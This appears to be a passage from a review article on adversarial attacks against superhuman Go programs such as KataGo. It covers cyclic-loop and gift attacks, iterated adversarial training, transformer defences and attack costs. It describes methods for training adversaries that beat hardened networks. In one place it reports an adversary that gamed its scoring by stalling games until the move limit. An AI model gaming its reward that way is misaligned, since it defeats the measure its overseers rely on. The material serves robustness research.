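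Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against a victim using a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move every time. Because a million visits had already failed in these games, the result is weak evidence of how often a billion would fail in general. More search prevents many of these blunders, but no practical amount would prevent them all when even ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

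### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, on two other programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though it was still predicting KataGo's replies. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack, one of the researchers points out that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top human player would normally imply a place in the top 250.

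Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, on cyclic positions by hand, and all three misjudged them badly, so the low rates don't show that the other programs evaluate loops correctly. According to an experienced player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the adversary has memorised particular sequences for setting up the loop. Another program may choose differently between two almost equally good moves, which can spoil the sequence even if the program hasn't detected the threat.

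A human can adapt more easily. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine used the same strategy without computer help and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS. *Human games*, another page of the researchers' website, says that he captured the loop in the 15th game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would beat practically anyone. His wins are probably the best evidence that the bots misjudge loops in general, since he could not have been relying on exact sequences or on access to a bot's network.

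### Why KataGo misjudges loops

Wu's explanation is that the network counts the same liberties several times. KataGo's network is convolutional, and its basic operation lets each point on the board receive information only from the points next to it. To count the liberties of a large group, it could pass running totals from stone to stone, one step at a time. One way to write such a rule is

$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}.$$

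Here $m_{i\to j}$ is the total passed from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$, $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and the sum runs over $i$'s other neighbours of the same colour. If the group has no loops, the totals stop growing once they reach its ends, and the count is correct (ignoring liberties shared by two stones). A loop has no ends, so the totals keep growing. If a ring of 20 stones has 5 liberties and the network applies the rule 40 times, each total goes round the ring twice and reaches 10. Every stone receives a total of 10 from each side, so the group appears to have about 20 liberties and looks safe.

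A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large loops in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play does little to teach the network this method. Small rings around a single point are common, but the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

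The essay itself expresses doubt that this explanation is complete, because KataGo can handle simpler problems where the liberties lie inside a group. Wu answers that those problems contain no large loop. In many misjudged positions, KataGo's evaluation becomes correct when he breaks the loop, even if the inner stones remain surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. However, KataGo also misjudged the loop in Pelrine's annotated game, which was one stone short of closing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network treats such a near-loop as closed.

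Later evidence counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. In a position on an 11×11 board that Black was winning, the program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, this fell to 2%. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), they also report that a hybrid of the two designs is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. The rest of Wu's account could still be right, since a transformer trained by self-play also sees very few large loops and might learn the same faulty shortcut.

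Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside Latest by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one without. At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels (separate maps of the board that each layer computes) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on cyclic positions. They did not stand out when the researchers moved a stone in a loop that was already broken, so they seem to respond specifically to loops.

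This doesn't show that those channels cause the mistake. The retrained network already differed from Latest in earlier layers, most clearly from about layer 21, so layer 26 may only pass on an earlier error. The comparison also covers only a few positions. Altering those channels and checking whether KataGo judged loops better would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues report no such experiment.

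## Attacks on Go programs hardened against the exploit

After the cyclic attack became public, KataGo's developers began training the program on cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues tested how well this worked and tried two other defences: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. All three defended programs beat the original cyclic adversary in nearly every game. But that adversary was a *fixed* attacker, whose network had stopped training before these games. The researchers then used *adaptive* attackers, which they trained again against each defended program with the same search and training method as before, and found winning attacks on all three.

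They compare the cost of each attack with the compute used to train its victim. Their measure of how expensive a victim $v$ is to beat is roughly

$$C_p(v)=\min_a\,\{\text{compute to train } a \;:\; a \text{ beats } v \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\},$$

where $a$ may use no more compute per move than $v$. A second program as good as $v$ would win half its games against $v$, so $C_{0.5}(v)$ is at most the compute used to train $v$ itself. A successful attack can lower this upper limit, but it can't show that no cheaper attack exists.

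The tables below give two figures for each attack's training compute, both as a share of the victim's. The first is the total, including the training of any earlier adversary that the attack started from. The second covers only the new training against the defended program and is calculated from the reported GPU-days.

### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its value head learns from the results which side was winning. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as online players found other kinds of cyclic position. Two months after the change, Wu wrote in the comments on *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

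The original adversary soon stopped working. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) even without search, whereas Latest without search had lost every game. Tseng and colleagues report that the December 2023 network never lost to it. New training brought the attacks back:

| KataGo network | Attack | Victim's visits | Attack's wins | Total cost | New training only |
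|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 4% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 3% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | 5% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 0.7% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues trained the first of these attacks by fine-tuning their original adversary, and Tseng's team trained the others. Tseng's team estimates that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks are superhuman with only 64 visits, so both were superhuman in all their games in the table.

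The cyclic attack on the December 2023 network builds nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because KataGo's training had left fewer shapes to exploit. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

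The team then found another attack, which gets KataGo to form a larger, oblong loop. It needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, and its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training to save compute. It also wins 35% of games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network, more than the attack trained specifically against that network. So KataGo already had this weakness in December, after a year of training on cyclic positions.

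The earlier cyclic attack had taken almost four times as much new training. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow curriculum and bad luck, since the first attack may have settled on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve. They don't think the December network was harder to exploit. Comparing the amount of training in single runs is therefore a poor way to judge which network is more robust.

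Pelrine also copied both cyclic attacks by hand against the December network. The first took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The large loop worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on the *superko* rule rather than on loops. Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. Suppose White has a single stone in danger and adds a second stone next to it. Black captures both by playing one stone, which White would normally capture in return. But recapturing would leave the board as it was before White added the second stone, so superko forbids it.

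*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, calls this a "sending-two-receiving-one" situation. The adversary sets up the position so that capturing the two stones revives one of its own dead groups. KataGo should be able to avoid this mistake, since it trained under superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Even without superko, giving up the stones would gain KataGo nothing.

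Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to attack loops. During training, it learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they hit the 900-move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, which could give the adversary a win in a game it would have lost if play had continued. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

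The attack's win rate falls sharply when the victim uses more than 1,024 visits. According to Pelrine, KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift move, but not enough to find what follows. The punishment always comes within a small, fixed number of moves, so a longer search usually finds it, whereas in a cyclic attack the capture can come much later than the mistake. Pelrine could make the gift attack work by hand against KataGo at one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, similarly suspects that the collapse comes a few steps beyond what the network can predict.

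The gift-adversary won no games against Latest, even when Latest used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions it creates. The adversary probably relies on move sequences that only the newer networks will play.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training covered attacks only after someone had found them and written down positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both finding attacks and training against them. They started with Latest as the victim and the original cyclic-adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim until its results stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the current adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

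The victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so the 18% of games played against the adversary supplied about 10% of its training data. In preliminary tests, using much more adversary data often made the victim weaker, and using less than 5% slowed its progress against the attack.

With 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games, but rarely in 100%, even though the adversaries are terrible at ordinary Go. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The defence reduced playing strength only slightly. At 4,096 visits, the final victim's estimated rating is 107 points below Latest's and still far above any human's.

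It did much worse against new attacks:

| Attack on the final victim | Victim's visits | Attack's wins | Total cost | New training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% | 4% |
| Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| Atari attack | 512 | 81% | 5% | 4% |
| Atari attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Stalling attack | 512 | 91% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Stalling attack | 4,096 | 5% | 9% | 0.7% |

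The ninth-round adversary trained only against victims using up to 512 visits, but it still won 42% of games against a victim using 65,536. Its 59% win rate at 4,096 visits is weak evidence by itself, because the undefended Latest beats the same victim 66% of the time through good play when both use 4,096 visits. The adversary, however, wins by capturing a loop that an amateur could easily save.

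All nine adversaries attacked loops, but the group inside the loop varied. The first adversary used a small living group, the second a very large one, and the ninth a small diamond. A human would see these as the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all, but the victims had to learn each variation separately. Other programs shared the remaining weakness. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, even though it had not trained against that network.

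This kind of training might achieve more than the experiment showed. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defence, and the team cut some attacks short. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight were weak against victims with 16 or more visits, so the victims that trained against them may have learned little. More rounds against stronger attackers might have produced a better defence, but would have required much more compute.

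### Did the defence make attacks more expensive?

The ninth-round adversary came from the same training process as its victim. A real attacker would usually see only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate victims.

They named the first after *atari*, the Go term for a group with one liberty left. It started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack, but still ended up attacking loops. The adversary gets the victim to build a loop held together by *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary also leaves many of its own stones open to capture. When it threatens to split a joint, the victim connects, which fills the loop's last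 liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing one of the exposed stones instead.

After 500 GPU-days of training, this adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit Latest, so the defended program was no harder to attack at low visits. But the win rate stalled as the visits increased. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the researchers' website, concludes that the victim is easy to attack until it uses a lot of search.

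The second adversary started from the finished cyclic-adversary, which had already learned to beat victims with long searches, but it stalled too. It passes for its first few moves. When it plays Black, this works only because a KataGo setting stops the victim from passing in reply. If the victim could pass, the game would end and White would win. Tseng and colleagues expect that without this setting, training would have found another cyclic attack.

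The defence therefore seems to have increased the compute needed to find attacks that work against long searches, though it is hard to tell by how much. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, and either of the new attacks might have done the same with more training. The ninth-round adversary shows that such strategies still exist, although it took five times as much total compute as the atari attack.

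### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

Wu's explanation of the weakness depends partly on KataGo's convolutional design. *Vision transformer*, also on the researchers' website, notes that the other programs known to be vulnerable share this design.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer by self-play. They began with 4 layers and moved to 8 and then 16 as the smaller networks stopped improving. The final network took 563 GPU-days to train, far less than KataGo. It needs a lot of search to play well, but they estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and becomes superhuman at 65,536. A version playing at about the level of the best humans won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening sequence, which KataGo had learned from specially added positions.

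Without further training, the original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The original adversary had taken about four times as much compute to train as the transformer, and fine-tuning took another 73% of the transformer's compute, for a total of 467%. These percentages are high by the standards of the other experiments, largely because so little compute went into training the transformer. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack with a loop.

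The result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, though it may still make a difference. The commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had suspected convolution accepted that this guess looked wrong, but pointed out that the attack on the transformer looks different from the original. It tends to build smaller groups inside the loop and leave less open space on the board. However, the attack also works very well against a small convolutional network that the team trained in the same way for comparison, so it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

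The convolutional network and the transformer both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust.

A much deeper transformer might still do better, since 16 layers may be too few to follow a loop across the whole board. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers would probably not fix the problem, because the transformer is still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where depth should matter less. They consider self-play a more likely cause, because a program that trains only against an opponent with the same weaknesses has little incentive to explore positions that would expose them. They did not test this by training a comparable program in another way.

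### A hybrid network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Yan-Ru Ju and colleagues, gives some evidence about both explanations. It compares ResTNet, a network of seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both networks learned by imitating a million games between strong human players, not by self-play.

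The researchers took 24 openings from games in which the original cyclic-adversary had attacked KataGo, each with a loop already on the board. Each network played 30 games from every opening. The adversary won 70.44% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet also made smaller errors when predicting who would own the loop at the end of the game. In ordinary play against four older KataGo networks, ResTNet won 60.9% of its games and the convolutional network won 53.6%.

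The improvement is large, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet. Against the pure transformer, the adversary won 2.5% of games before fine-tuning and 78% after, although the second figure is for a victim with 128 times as many visits. ResTNet's 23.91% comes from a different kind of test, in which the adversary didn't have to lure it into forming a loop. Still, the result measures resistance to one known attack, and an adversary trained against ResTNet might do much better.

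The convolutional network's result also makes it harder to argue that self-play alone is the cause. This network learned from human games, yet in an example from the paper it wrongly predicted that the trapped loop would survive. The other half of Wu's explanation, that threatened loops are scarce, would account for both cases, since such loops are probably rare in human games too. The evidence is limited, because a ten-block network might also lose some of these games because it is weaker overall.

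### KataGo networks since May 2024

The KataGo project released its first 28-block network on 2 May 2024. Tseng and colleagues attacked an 18-block network from the same month instead, because running the larger one would have required merging a new version of KataGo into their modified code.

KataGo has improved considerably since then. Its *Extra Networks* page has a network that competitive users fine-tuned privately in 2024 and posted in April 2025. In March 2026, an outside researcher contributed a stronger 28-block network, trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser. A 40-block network followed in April, and KataGo began using it to generate self-play games.

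KataGo next added transformers. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for a May release, lists experimental support for training them, although the playing program could not run them until that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes KataGo's new transformer networks as significantly stronger with the same number of playouts.

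KataGo's public data has included games from cyclic positions since December 2022, so networks trained on it probably resist the older attacks. But the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 were also trained on this data, and both lost to new attacks. No published adversary appears to have been trained against the 28-block networks or any of their successors, including the transformers. The most recent KataGo network known to have faced a newly trained adversary is the 18-block network of May 2024. Tseng's team last revised those results in January 2025.
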